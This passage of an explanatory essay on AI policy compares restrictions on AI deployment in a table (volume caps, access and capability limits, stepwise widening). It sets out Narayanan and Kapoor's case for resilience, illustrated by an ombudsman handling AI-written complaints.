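| Substitution-only cap | Little effect, since crime uses ordinary tasks | Easier testing, but high-stakes tasks allowed | Little effect, since AI research is allowed | Allows it, and may make it worse |
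| Volume cap | Fewer fraudulent messages from each supplier | Each fault reaches fewer people | Slower AI research, if it covers computing | Slower replacement |
| Access limit | Keeps outsiders away, but not insiders | Keeps untrained users away | Little effect on the model's own behaviour | Concentrates influence among those with access |
| Capability limit | Strong, if nobody can reverse it | Fewer ways to fail | The most direct protection | Many narrow systems could still replace people |
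| Stepwise widening | Chance to spot abuse early | Finds common faults before they spread | Depends on what the tests reveal | More time to notice, if someone measures it |

No single limit in the table does well in every column, and an organisation would usually combine several. The imaginary bank might give its model access to one letter at a time, limit how many drafts it can write in a day, and add tasks to the model's list only with outside approval. For a company training the most capable models, limits on computing and ability matter much more than a list of tasks.

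In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restriction should be the main approach. They argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They say that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce as the knowledge spreads, and that it creates single points of failure because everyone then depends on the same few systems. They would rather strengthen ordinary defences, collect better evidence about how people use AI and help more organisations learn to use it well.

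An ombudsman with more staff, a page limit and software that checks whether a cited law exists could cope with the flood of AI-written complaints. These preparations would also help if the extra complaints had another cause, such as a banking scandal. Resilience like this helps with second-order effects whatever their cause, so nobody has to decide which tasks are new.

Responding to failures after they happen works less well when the first failure is too large to recover from, or when the harm weakens the institutions that are supposed to respond. It also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when methods improve quickly. METR's findings concern the methods, so they don't refute this. But the Pentagon moved its classified work to new AI models in about seven months, which suggests a large organisation can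 change quickly once it has learned to use one model. An ombudsman who needs two years to recruit and train staff may not have that long, and a cap on the volume of complaints from professional firms would help in the meantime.
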